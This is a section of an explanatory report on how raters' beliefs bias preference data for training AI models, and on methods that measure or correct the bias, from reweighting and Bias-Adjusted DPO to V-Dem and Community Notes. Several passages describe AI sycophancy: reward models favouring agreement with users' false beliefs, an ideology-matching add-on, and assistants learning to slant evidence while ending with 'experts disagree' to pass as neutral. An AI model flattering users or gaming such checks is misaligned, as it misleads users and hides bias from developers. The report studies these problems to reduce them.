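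Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative values, since nobody has measured the real ones, to show why such a shift would matter if it existed. If 20% of labels came from strained raters, and strain raised the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall share of comforting choices would rise by 3 points, and buying more labels would not reduce that rise. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. With raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

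Strain could be mistaken for an effect of belief only if it affected believers and non-believers differently. That could happen if a vendor's office in one country, where most people hold the belief, also handled the most upsetting prompts. Developers rarely record how raters feel, but they usually have timestamps that they can use to work out how long a rater has been working and how many sensitive prompts they have recently seen. A rater's belief about the minimum wage probably won't change during a workday, so if their preference for one stance grows steadily over the day, and the prompts come in random order, something other than prior belief is causing the change.

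### Checking the estimate

A developer can shuffle beliefs among raters to see how large a γ chance alone would produce. The developer randomly reassigns each rater's full set of belief answers to another rater, leaves the labels in place, estimates γ again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffled datasets produce a γ as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each rater's beliefs should stay together because shuffling them label by label would treat one person's many labels as independent. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 such shuffles to test whether people's stated priorities matched the features they rewarded, such as whether those who valued several viewpoints gave higher ratings to responses with more viewpoint phrases. The match was not clearly stronger for the real pairing of people and priorities than for the random ones (p = 0.17).

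Shuffling cannot rule out other causes, because an effect of raters' knowledge or preference for length would also survive it. Swapping topics is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that raters gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on the attributes the raters prioritised, with an average coefficient of 0.93. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average fell to −0.06. Similarly, a developer can try to predict labels on the minimum wage from raters' beliefs about vaccines. If beliefs about vaccines predict those labels nearly as well as beliefs about the minimum wage do, γ is probably measuring general ideology or some other lasting difference between the raters.

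Prompts with no disputed claim provide another test. Two answers about a spreadsheet formula don't address the minimum wage, so believers and non-believers should choose between them in the same proportions. If 70% of believers but only 55% of non-believers pick the longer answer, the groups differ in taste, and γ may include some of that difference. The developer can also estimate γ separately in two random halves of the raters. When *Who and What?* did this with a large international dataset of toxicity ratings, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both halves.

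Finally, a useful estimate should help to predict labels that the developer set aside before fitting the model. In a pool that is three-quarters believers, someone who ignores beliefs does best on disputed pairs by always guessing A, and is right 70% of the time. Guessing A for believers and B for non-believers is right 75% of the time. If one pair in fifty is disputed, this 5-point gain adds only 0.1 points to accuracy across the whole dataset. In Chen and colleagues' results, personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 points, while a better model without it improved them by 1.11. A developer should therefore measure the gain on disputed pairs alone.

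Even a large gain has limited meaning if the test labels come from the same raters. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, a bias that the whole pool shares will also be in the test labels, so a model that has learned it will score well. A second pool with a different mix of beliefs provides a harder test. For the pair in the running example, the model without γ predicts that 70% of any pool will prefer A, while the model with γ predicts 60% in a pool that is half believers. About 200 new labels from such a pool would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

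## Correcting labels and models

A developer that has estimated the belief effect can use the estimate to change what the assistant learns. It can give some raters' labels more weight so that the pool reflects a chosen mix of beliefs, or replace the labels with a prediction of what a neutral rater would choose. It can also leave the labels alone and add a bias term to the training formula to account for the influence of beliefs, so that the assistant doesn't learn it. In the running example, three-quarters of the raters are believers, and 70% of the pool prefers response A. Reweighting the pool to an even mix of believers and non-believers lowers that figure to 60%, while the prediction for a neutral rater is 62%.

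### Reweighting raters

Survey researchers often have too many respondents of one kind, and they correct for this with weights. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to raters. To get an even mix in the running example, believers need a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and non-believers need 0.5/0.25, or 2. PAIR copies labels instead of using fractional weights, so each non-believer's label would appear three times and each believer's once. A's share is then 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.

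Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends more on fewer people. With 150 believers and 50 non-believers, the weighted share is about as precise as one from 150 equally weighted labels. With 190 believers and 10 non-believers, it is about as precise as one from 38. Weights also can't help a pair that no non-believer judged. If four raters judge each pair, as in MultiPref, and three-quarters of the pool are believers, 32% of pairs will have only believers, so the weights work only on average across many pairs.

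Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters, half of them more likely than the other half to find a tweet offensive. They deleted half the labels from the more easily offended group, then used PAIR to copy the ones that remained. A model trained on the adjusted labels estimated the share of raters who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on the balanced labels, but its yes-or-no predictions hardly changed. PAIR did not clearly improve results for hate speech, which few of the raters saw in any tweet.

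*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes assistants trained on PRISM with raters matched to the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. In one version, the researchers drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery and discarded everyone else's labels. In the other, they kept all the labels and weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn. They judged the models against principles from a representative US panel. The lottery version ranked first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat ordinary training.

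The lottery version surprisingly did better, even though the weights reproduce what an average panel would give and use more data. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, so the result may be luck. Matching a panel on demographics also doesn't match it on beliefs.

Even with beliefs on record, the developer has to choose which mix of beliefs to weight the pool toward, and an even split isn't inherently the right one. If 30% of the public believed the claim, A would get 52% in a pool weighted to match the public. Reweighting is therefore a way to decide whose views count, which may be what a developer wants for value questions, but it doesn't remove any rater's belief from their label.

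### Predicting the neutral rater's label

Once the developer has the neutral prediction for a pair, it can train the reward model to give A a 62% chance of winning instead of training it on the original labels. If the formula is right, the neutral prediction is the same whether three-quarters or one-quarter of the raters were believers.

The figure for neutral belief differs from the 60% of an even mix because it averages the two groups' log-odds instead of their percentages. The same step in log-odds changes a percentage less as it approaches 100, so going from neutral to certain belief adds 18 points, while going to certain disbelief subtracts 22.

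In the exact solution for DPO with β = 0.1, the difference between 60% and 62% changes the odds of A by a factor of 2.3. The 60% is also a vote among people who have made up their minds, whereas the 62% is a forecast about someone who has not.

No fixed weighting of raters can match the neutral rater on every pair. In the running example, believers would need 55% of the weight to produce the neutral share of 62%. If A's quality gap were 2 instead of 0.490, the neutral share would be 88%, and believers would need 66% of the weight. In a related general definition, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls a target individually recoverable if, for every question, some weighting of the raters reproduces the target's choices. The weights may differ from question to question, so the developer has to know which rater gave which label.

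The neutral prediction also has weaknesses. With ten raters per pair, much of the prediction comes from the formula and from data on other pairs. If the pool contains no undecided raters, the developer is predicting the choices of a kind of rater it has never observed.

### A bias term in training

Bias-Adjusted DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, works on individual labels during training. The developer first declares an attribute that some responses have, such as a signature with a woman's name. Each rater then gets a number θ (theta) for how strongly they lean toward that attribute. For one label, the loss that training tries to reduce is

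−ln σ(u + θd)

- u is the assistant's margin. It measures how much more the assistant has come to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model, multiplied by β.
- d is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise.
- σ converts log-odds into a probability, so σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is 73%.

When θ is zero for everyone, this is ordinary DPO. The rescaling factor that cancels in DPO still cancels here, because the bias term is added to the response's score. The developer can therefore train the assistant and the θs together, without a separate reward model.

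Each label pushes the assistant toward the chosen response, and more surprising labels push harder. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a label is σ(−u), the probability that the current model gives to the opposite choice. The bias term changes this to σ(−u − θd). At the start of training u is zero, so every label in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. For a rater with a θ of 1, a label that agrees with the rater's leaning instead gets a weight of 0.27, and a label that goes against it gets 0.73. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the weight stays at 0.5.

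These weights can cancel a rater's leaning exactly. Suppose two responses are identical except for the signature. A rater with a θ of 1 picks the favoured name 73% of the time, and each of those labels has a weight of 0.27. The other 27% of labels each have a weight of 0.73. Both groups have the same total weight, so this rater's labels don't train the assistant to prefer either name.

### What the labels leave open

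These corrections depend on having the right θs, and labels determine only part of them. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels identify the differences between raters if the raters are linked through shared pairs in which only one response has the attribute. If one rater leans 0.7 further toward a name than another, we can then estimate that difference with enough labels.

The labels cannot determine the average level of the raters' θ. Subtracting c from every rater's θ and adding it to the value of the attribute itself changes no predicted label, but it multiplies the assistant's odds of giving a response with the attribute by e^(c/β). When β = 0.1, a shift of only c = 0.1 multiplies those odds by 2.7.

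Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to settle the level. By default, the θs start at zero and learn much faster than the assistant does, so they absorb nearly all of the shared leaning. The assistant then shows the attribute at roughly the same rate as before preference training, and keeps any bias it already had. Alternatively, the developer can set a target rate, such as half of all signatures for each gender. Using a fixed term chosen for that purpose and no raters, they reduced one model's rate of women's names from 96% to 50%. A target works for names because an even split is a plausible idea of fairness, but nobody knows what a fair length for an answer would be.

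### Results for names, length and formatting

Ferrara and colleagues ran their main tests on two datasets and two open models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. One dataset came from the sixty simulated raters, with their planted biases toward names. The other was MultiPref, whose real raters tended to prefer longer answers. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the method, one with a single θ for all raters and one with a shared θ plus an individual deviation for each rater.

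| What the researchers measured | Before preference training | After DPO | After Bias-Adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded names, smaller model | 50% | 96% | 54% to 55% |
| Black-coded names, smaller model | 52% | 99% | 60% to 61% |
| Woman-coded names, larger model | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded names, larger model | 52% | 99% | 55% to 56% |
| Answer length, smaller model | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 335 to 341 tokens |
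| Answer length, larger model | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 to 347 tokens |

The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the favoured names, with no loss in quality according to an AI judge. It removed about half of the added length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing all of it might not have been an improvement. In a third test, ordinary DPO barely changed how often the models used formatting, so there was little to remove.

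The correction depended heavily on learning speed. When each of MultiPref's 227 raters had a separate θ and no shared one, the method removed only 17% of the added length, because each θ was trained on one person's labels and changed too slowly. When the assistant learned four times as fast, the share of the name bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race. A developer who copies the loss but not the training settings could get a much weaker correction.

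These are all surface attributes of a response. A program can detect a name, a word count or a bulleted list with almost no errors, but coding a response's stance takes judgment. Most raters also leaned the same way, except on race, where a third of the simulated raters leaned against the names that the others favoured. A single shared θ predicted that third's labels no better than chance, while individual θs predicted them with 69% accuracy. Beliefs on a disputed claim would routinely split raters like this.

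### What recorded beliefs would add

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the running example, with one response on each side of the claim. Without recorded beliefs, the labels show only that the log-odds of preferring the supporting response are 1.386 for some raters and −0.405 for others. The table below gives three ways to divide those figures between the value of the response and the bias of the raters, all of which fit the labels equally well.

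| Value of the supporting response | Bias of the first group | Bias of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | −0.405 |
| 0.490 | 0.896 | −0.896 |
| 1.386 | 0 | −1.792 |

The default version of Bias-Adjusted DPO would end up near the first row. The assistant would keep the stance it had before preference training, and the correction would remove any real advantage of the supporting responses along with the bias. In the last row, the believers are unbiased and all the bias belongs to the other group.

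Once beliefs are recorded, the developer can replace the free θ with γb, the belief effect multiplied by the rater's stated belief. A rater who answered 50 out of 100 has a b of zero, so no bias term. This measured zero point picks out the second row. The result also no longer depends on the mix of raters. When the assistant's margin for A reaches 0.490, a believer's label for A has a weight of 0.2 and a believer's label for B has a weight of 0.8. Believers choose A 80% of the time, so the effects of their labels on the margin cancel. The effects of non-believers' labels cancel at the same margin, so adding more believers doesn't change it.

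Recorded beliefs do not prove that zero is the right target. People with no view on the claim may still prefer the supporting response for a bad reason, perhaps because it sounds more hopeful. If everyone shares that preference, it remains in the 0.490 figure. Where zero falls also depends on how the belief question is worded and coded. When the non-believers in the example were merely undecided, the neutral share was 40% instead of 62%.

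Ferrara and colleagues suggest that future work fix the level using labels from a few raters known to be unbiased. Undecided raters are the obvious candidates for a disputed claim, and their labels offer at least a partial check. If the second row is right, about 62% of them should prefer A. With 100 such raters the margin of error is about 10 points, so a result near 62% would rule out 40% but not 70%. But if they are undecided because they have never thought about the subject, agreement with the prediction is weak evidence of what a well-informed neutral person would choose.

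### Keeping the disagreement

Reweighting, neutral prediction and bias terms all produce a single set of preferences for everyone. Other methods preserve the differences between raters, which suits questions about values better. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three possible aims for such methods: to cover the range of views people hold, to answer faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, or to give each answer as often as people in some population would.

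EM-DPO, by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues, assumes that raters belong to a few hidden types. It trains one assistant per type by alternating between two steps. First it trains each assistant on all the labels, counting a rater's labels more if the rater probably belongs to that type. Then it updates those probabilities by checking which assistant best predicts each rater's labels. A companion method mixes the finished assistants so that no type is served too badly.

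Ferrara and colleagues ran their own version of EM-DPO on the planted name biases, where the raters belonged to three types of 20. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type and barely reduced the shared preference for women's names, since a preference that all types share appears in every assistant. This was a rival's test with a small model, so it is weak evidence against the method in general. But a developer who had recorded raters' beliefs could train one assistant on believers' labels and another on non-believers' without inferring raters' types.

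Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many women it should contain, and the system fills the seats with raters from the dataset and combines their predicted labels. In the running example, a jury of six believers and six non-believers would favour A by about seven to five, which again corresponds to the 60% from an even mix.

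Unlike reweighting, jury learning lets the developer change the jury without retraining the model, and it can show how the jurors divided. It needs enough labels from each person to predict that person's choices. Jurors chosen by demographic group may all hold the same belief. If raters' beliefs are recorded, the developer can choose jurors by their position on the claim itself.

Another approach takes less computation because it leaves the main model alone and adjusts only its output. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) had two open language models classify tweets as left, centre or right. One of the models called almost everything left. They trained a small add-on that reads the model's internal state and produces two numbers. The first shifts the scores between left and right, and the second subtracts points from both and adds some of them to the centre. After training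 on 20% of the labelled tweets, the add-on raised accuracy from 45% to 66% for one model and from 47% to 67% for the other.

Xia and colleagues present this as a way to match a given rater's ideology, and a company could store one small add-on per ideology. But they tested it against the dataset's standard labels, not against individual raters with known politics. They also tested it only on naming a tweet's leaning, which is a different task from choosing the better of two responses or writing one. An assistant that used such an add-on to match each user's ideology would come close to being designed for sycophancy.

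Methods of this kind need separate tests for each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps these rates still correctly predicts 50% overall, so a developer who checked only the total would miss the errors for both groups.

### When response A is simply true

A belief correction does the most harm when applied to a settled fact. Suppose the claim in the running example is true and the believers prefer A because they know this. A's apparent lead is 0.847 in the original pool, but predicting the neutral rater's label cuts it to 0.490, and an even mix cuts it to 0.405.

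The harm would show in the assistant's answers to questions with known answers. Tests on raters' labels won't reveal it, because a model with the belief term predicts individual labels better than one without it, whether the beliefs are right or wrong. Before using a correction, a developer should train one assistant with it and one without it, then compare their accuracy on fact-checked claims that were not in the training data. If the corrected assistant hedges more on true claims or accepts more false ones, the correction is affecting claims it shouldn't, and the developer should switch off the belief term for settled claims.

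Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose a correction that depends on the truth from the start. It lowers the score of a response that agrees with the user, but only if the user's claim is false. The penalty is just large enough that training doesn't make the assistant agree with false claims more often than it did before. For a given prompt, it is

β ln(M₁/M₀)

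or zero if that is negative. M₁ is the average of e^(q/β) over the responses the reference model might give that agree with the user, and M₀ is the same average over those that do not. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction meets the condition while changing the trained assistant less. They did not train a model with it.

Reward models do seem to need some correction. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated false beliefs, and had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. One explanation they offer is that raters sometimes share the user's misconception. A developer could test this by recording raters' beliefs.

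### When the bias moves elsewhere

A correction can also improve the attribute it targets while making something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and added a length penalty. Answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on a set of open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

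Ferrara and colleagues saw the same thing with names. When they declared gender but not race, the method removed just 28% of the gender bias, compared with about 90% when they declared both. The model still favoured the names that raters liked most, which belonged to Black women, so the undeclared racial preference also preserved a gender preference.

Many other features of a response correlate with its stance. Raters who hold a belief may like a response for its conclusion, but also because it puts the supporting evidence first or cites sources they trust. If the bias term covers only the conclusion, the assistant could learn to give four paragraphs of evidence for one side and then end every answer with "experts disagree". A program that codes stance from the conclusion would code these answers as neutral, so the correction would appear to have worked.

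Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't rule out that a correction moved a bias instead of removing it. They construct four cases in which every such score is identical, even for a tester who knows the true quality of each response. The cases differ only in the developer's starting model. After training, one is a clean success, one improves quality but shifts another bias, one moves the bias and gains nothing, and one overcorrects. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it.

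The missing evidence has to come from the trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different starting models, each with and without the correction, and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. For a belief correction, a developer should also count the facts given for each side and ask new raters from both sides whether the answers are fair. These checks will miss any side effect that the developer does not measure.

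### When the assistant stays the same

Some corrections improve the fit to raters' labels but barely change the assistant. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a reward model's scores to each rater's use of the scale, since one person's 60 may be another's 80. On PRISM, this cut the error in predicting raters' scores by 8.6%. Stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change which response the model ranks higher, so the model agreed with raters' choices on 68.3% of pairs both before and after. Raj points out that reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so the adjustment can still change the result of training.

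Individual bias terms have a similar limit. In Ferrara and colleagues' name experiment, the estimated individual θs closely matched the planted ones. They predicted labels on race-coded names with 75% accuracy, compared with 65% for a single shared θ. But the assistants trained with individual and shared θs were nearly identical. An assistant has no information about who labelled its training data, so it can learn only what raters have in common.

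A belief correction can make little difference to the assistant's choices even when it changes the common part. In the running example, it lowers A's gap from 0.847 to 0.490. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either response, then under the exact solution with β = 0.1 it chooses A 99.98% of the time without the correction and 99.3% with it. Real training does not reach the exact solution, but the example shows that a fairer estimate of the raters' preference does not produce an even-handed assistant. A developer that wants answers to present both sides has to include balanced responses among the candidates so that raters can choose them.

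The correction has far more effect when two responses are close in quality. Suppose B is slightly better, with a quality gap of −0.3, and the pool and belief effect are unchanged. Then 54% of raters prefer A, although a neutral rater would choose it only 43% of the time. If the assistant starts at even odds between the two, the exact solution of ordinary DPO raises its probability of choosing A to 84%. With the correction, that probability falls to 5%.

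Before training anything, a developer can count such reversals, which are the disputed pairs where the raw majority and the neutral prediction favour different responses. If there are hardly any, the correction probably isn't worth its risks. If there are many, the developer should train several assistants with the correction and several without, changing only the random seed within each set, and compare how often the two sets support each side on new prompts. If the difference is no larger than the spread between seeds, the correction has changed the developer's model of its raters but not the assistant.

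## Methods that do not record beliefs

Some developers inherit labels from raters they can no longer contact, and others would rather not ask raters about abortion or vaccines. They may still be able to infer which way raters lean from the labels alone, as Bias-Adjusted DPO does. Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for half a century, because they rely on opinionated people to judge how left-wing a politician or how democratic a country is.

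### Shifting and stretching a scale

When a survey asks people to place politicians on a left-right scale, two people who see a politician in the same way can still give different numbers. One may use the whole scale, while the other uses only the middle. Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, showed how to estimate these habits and remove them. Their model assumes that every politician has a true position and that people perceive it with some random error. Each person then shifts and stretches the scale in their own way when answering. Swatton, in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, writes the model as

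c + wX = Y + u

X is the number a person gives a politician, Y is the politician's true position and u is the random error. Each person has a shift c and a stretch w, which are the same for every politician. The method finds the values that minimize the squared errors. Since only relative positions matter, it sets the average position to zero.

Suppose three raters place three politicians on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

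| | Politician 1 | Politician 2 | Politician 3 | Shift c | Stretch w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 30 | 40 | 80 | −5 | 0.1 |
| Rater 2 | 40 | 45 | 65 | −10 | 0.2 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 20 | 60 | −3 | 0.1 |

No two raters gave any politician the same number, but the formula converts all three rows to the same positions of −2, −1 and 3. Rater 2 used a narrower range of numbers, and Rater 3 placed everyone 20 points further left than Rater 1 did. If each rater places themselves at 50, the formula puts Raters 1 and 2 at 0 and Rater 3 at 2, close to the most right-wing politician. The method can therefore correct what people say about their own politics, but researchers still have to ask them about it.

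In *Recovering a Basic Space from Issue Scales in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues applied the method to a 1980 US survey in which people placed four politicians and the two main parties on a left-right scale. The method put Edward Kennedy furthest to the left and Ronald Reagan furthest to the right. For 133 of the 885 respondents, the estimated stretch was negative, which means they saw the scale backwards, with Reagan and the Republicans to the left of Jimmy Carter and the Democrats.

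The method needs at least three items per person. Swatton proves that two items have no unique solution, because some shift and stretch will fit any two numbers perfectly. He warns that the standard software still returns an answer. An ordinary preference label compares only two responses, so a developer would have to ask raters to place three or more on a scale.

The Aldrich-McKelvey model suits ratings of stance better than ratings of quality. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did in the same AI answers, and the model could describe that difference by shifting or stretching each rater's scale. But when raters score quality, a belief raises the scores of responses on one side of an issue and lowers those on the other, which a single shift and stretch generally cannot reproduce. With many raters, stance ratings may not need the correction either. In a simulation with 500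 respondents, Swatton found that simple averages matched the true positions as closely as the Aldrich-McKelvey estimates did.

### Judges of democracy

Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, studied a bias that does depend on the item. They analysed eight measures of democracy from 1972 to 1988, all produced by three judges: Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman, who both worked on ratings for Freedom House, and Arthur Banks, who ran a separate archive of country data. Their model splits each rating into three parts:

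x = λ₁L + λ₂M + δ

L is the country's actual level of political liberty or democratic rule, M is the judge's systematic leaning about that country, and δ is random error. The λs represent how strongly L and M affect the measure. M can be separated from L because each judge supplied several measures. If Banks rates a country higher than the other judges do on all his measures, random error is an unlikely explanation.

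The model that included judges' leanings fitted better in every year than one without them. Banks's leaning accounted for nearly 40% of the variation between countries in his measure of the competitiveness of nominations. The judge's leaning accounted for about 10% of the variation in several other measures, and real differences in democracy accounted for 94% of the variation in Gastil's measure of political rights.

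Bollen and Paxton then tested which countries each judge favoured. For 1980, after controlling for traits such as religion and industrialisation, they found that Gastil's leaning was 0.88 standard deviations lower for Marxist-Leninist states than for others and Sussman's was 0.72 lower, while Banks's was 0.82 higher. News coverage of a country, and whether it was at war, explained little. Bollen and Paxton thus found an apparent political difference between the judges without anyone having asked them about their politics.

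These methods do not show which judge was right. Bollen and Paxton point out that agreement between judges is different from accuracy, and there is no agreed true score for democracy to check the judges against. If all three judges had underrated Marxist-Leninist states equally, the model would have treated those states as less democratic than they were. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to preference labels.

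A developer could borrow the design by asking raters to choose between responses and also score each one on accuracy, clarity and fairness. A rater who opposes the claim might mark the supporting response down on all three, even when other raters find it clear. But Bollen and Paxton had between 129 and 146 countries per judge for these comparisons, and a rater who sees one or two responses on a disputed claim provides far too little data for a separate estimate.

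### V-Dem's experts and their imaginary countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), run from the University of Gothenburg, has over 4,200 country experts, according to the 2026 edition of *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. Typically about five experts rate each country in each year, on questions such as whether the authorities respect people's freedom from political killings. Answers to that question run from 0 (not respected) to 4 (fully respected), and experts can disagree about where "somewhat" ends and "mostly" begins.

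Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2022), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project allows for this. Each expert perceives the country's true level z with some error, then compares that perception with personal thresholds. The probability that an expert gives rating k is

F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

The τs are the expert's thresholds, σ is the typical size of their errors, and F converts the result into a probability, usually with the normal distribution. Suppose a country's true level is 0.8 and two experts both have a σ of 0.5. If one expert's threshold for "mostly respected" is 0.5 and the other's is 1, the first has a 73% chance of choosing that option or a higher one and the second has a 34% chance. The model can explain this difference by the experts' thresholds, while a simple average would treat it as a disagreement about the country. The model also gives less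 weight to experts with larger errors.

The model can estimate thresholds only if experts rate the same cases, but most rate only one country. Experts in one country may all be strict and those in another all lenient, and researchers could not tell from the ratings alone. V-Dem therefore recruits some experts to rate a second country. Since 2016, it has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. A vignette might describe a country where police killed two opposition activists and prosecutors then charged the officers. All experts read the same facts, so systematic differences in their answers reflect differences in how they use the scale.

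Writing good vignettes takes some trial and error. V-Dem tries to place each one at the boundary between two options, and in 2018 it replaced about 20% of them because experts had ranked them inconsistently. Response rates among returning experts have often approached 80%.

A preference task with a five-point scale could use the same model to estimate what each rater means by "much better". The model would reveal less about raters' beliefs. V-Dem's vignettes leave out country names, so they show how strictly an expert applies the scale but not whether that expert favours a particular government. If all five experts on a country dislike its leaders, the vignettes will not show it.

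For preference labels, the developer should instead put the disputed claim into the shared cases. Every rater could label the same 20 pairs of responses, with the two responses in each pair differing only in stance. A rater who chooses the pro-nuclear response in 16 of the pairs probably leans that way. The estimate is rough, because a 95% confidence interval for that rater's true rate runs from about 57% to 92%. The pairs also measure the rater's labelling, which depends on both what the rater believes and how much that belief affects the choice.

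V-Dem learns about its experts from both their ratings and a separate questionnaire. According to its 2018 codebook, all experts complete the questionnaire after the survey. The project leaves the answers out of its public dataset and provides them for review only on special request.

### The Community Notes algorithm

Community Notes, a feature of the social media site X, estimates people's viewpoints from their votes. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X could publish the notes with the highest averages, but a large group that shared a political view could then get its own notes published. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Its core formula, which Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at the company described in 2022,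 is

predicted rating = μ + i + n + f × g

- μ is a constant for the whole dataset.
- i is how generous the rater is in general.
- n is the note's own score.
- f is the rater's viewpoint, as a positive or negative number.
- g is the note's lean on the same scale.

The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from past votes alone. It searches for the numbers, including viewpoints and note scores, that best reproduce those votes, with penalties for large values. The penalty is heavier on a note's score than on the viewpoints, so votes that viewpoints can explain add little to the score. X normally requires a score of at least 0.40 before it labels a note helpful and shows it to everyone.

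Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i = 0), and three-quarters of them have a viewpoint of +1 while the rest have −1. One note has a score of 0.3 and a lean of 0.4, so the majority's predicted rating is 0.9 and the minority's is 0.1. A second note has a score of 0.5 and no lean, so everyone's predicted rating is 0.7. Both notes have an average predicted rating of 0.7, but only the second, which both groups like, has a score that reaches 0.40.

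The same model would work for preference labels with little change:

ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = Δq + f × g

Here g is how strongly the pair divides the two viewpoints. The formula is the same as the one for the belief effect, but f replaces the recorded belief and g replaces the coded stance, so the developer doesn't need to ask raters anything or have anyone read the responses for stance.

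However, the votes do not fully determine the scores. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from every rater's viewpoint puts the groups at 0.5 and −1.5. If the leaning note's score also rises from 0.3 to 0.5, all the predicted ratings stay the same, but this note now reaches 0.40 as well. The penalties therefore determine where zero falls, and the penalty on viewpoints pulls zero toward the average rater. If most raters are on one side, this can make that side's favourites look more widely liked than they are. Recorded beliefs avoid this problem because they have a fixed zero point.

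The algorithm also finds whatever divides raters most, which may not be a belief. On X, where people argue mainly about politics and news, the main division broadly follows left and right. In a general preference dataset, raters could easily divide most over whether they like long answers. Raters must also have judged the same responses, which rules out datasets such as PRISM.

Most of the evidence on Community Notes concerns the effects or accuracy of published notes. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared about 40,000 posts that had attracted proposed notes and estimated that attaching a note reduced later reposts by 46% and later likes by 44%. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Both results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but neither group tested whether the viewpoint formula picks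 better notes than a simple average would.

The main drawback of requiring agreement, as X's Community Notes does, is that few notes pass. In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported that more than 90% of 1.7 million notes had never been published. X can leave a post without a note, but an assistant has to answer the user. A developer who kept only the labels on which both sides agreed would have little training data on the most disputed questions.

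Developers can also use the algorithm's scores as a training signal. Haiwen Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI models write notes and learn from how people with different viewpoints rate them. The method rewards a model for writing notes that both sides accept, much as Stray's rule of equal approval would, but it infers people's sides from their ratings instead of asking them.

### Asking what other people would say

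A developer can also ask raters to predict everyone else's judgments as well as give their own. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this in two experiments with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans. Participants rated how far they agreed that short statements about the minimum wage, the death penalty, abortion and gun control were arguments, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). The researchers considered all the statements to be arguments, and had chosen ones on which a pilot study found a political difference.

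After giving their own ratings, participants predicted the average rating of a group. In the larger experiment, the group was about 1,000 people, half Democrats and half Republicans. In the smaller one, participants made a separate prediction for each party, and the researchers averaged the two. The table shows the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican.

| | Gap in own ratings | Gap in predictions |
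|---|---|---|
| Larger experiment, Democratic arguments | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Larger experiment, Republican arguments | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Smaller experiment, Democratic arguments | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Smaller experiment, Republican arguments | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans almost disappears in their predictions, but this is partly because predictions varied much less overall. In the larger experiment, the average Democrat and Republican differed by about 0.36 standard deviations in their own ratings and about 0.2 in their predictions. By that measure, asking for predictions removed a little under half of the difference.

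The predictions were also sometimes wrong. Participants' own ratings of the Democratic arguments averaged about 0.67, but their predictions averaged about 0.58. They had overestimated how firmly Republicans would reject these arguments. Even Republicans expected the group to rate the arguments lower than they themselves had. The gap between the parties can therefore be small even when both make the same mistake.

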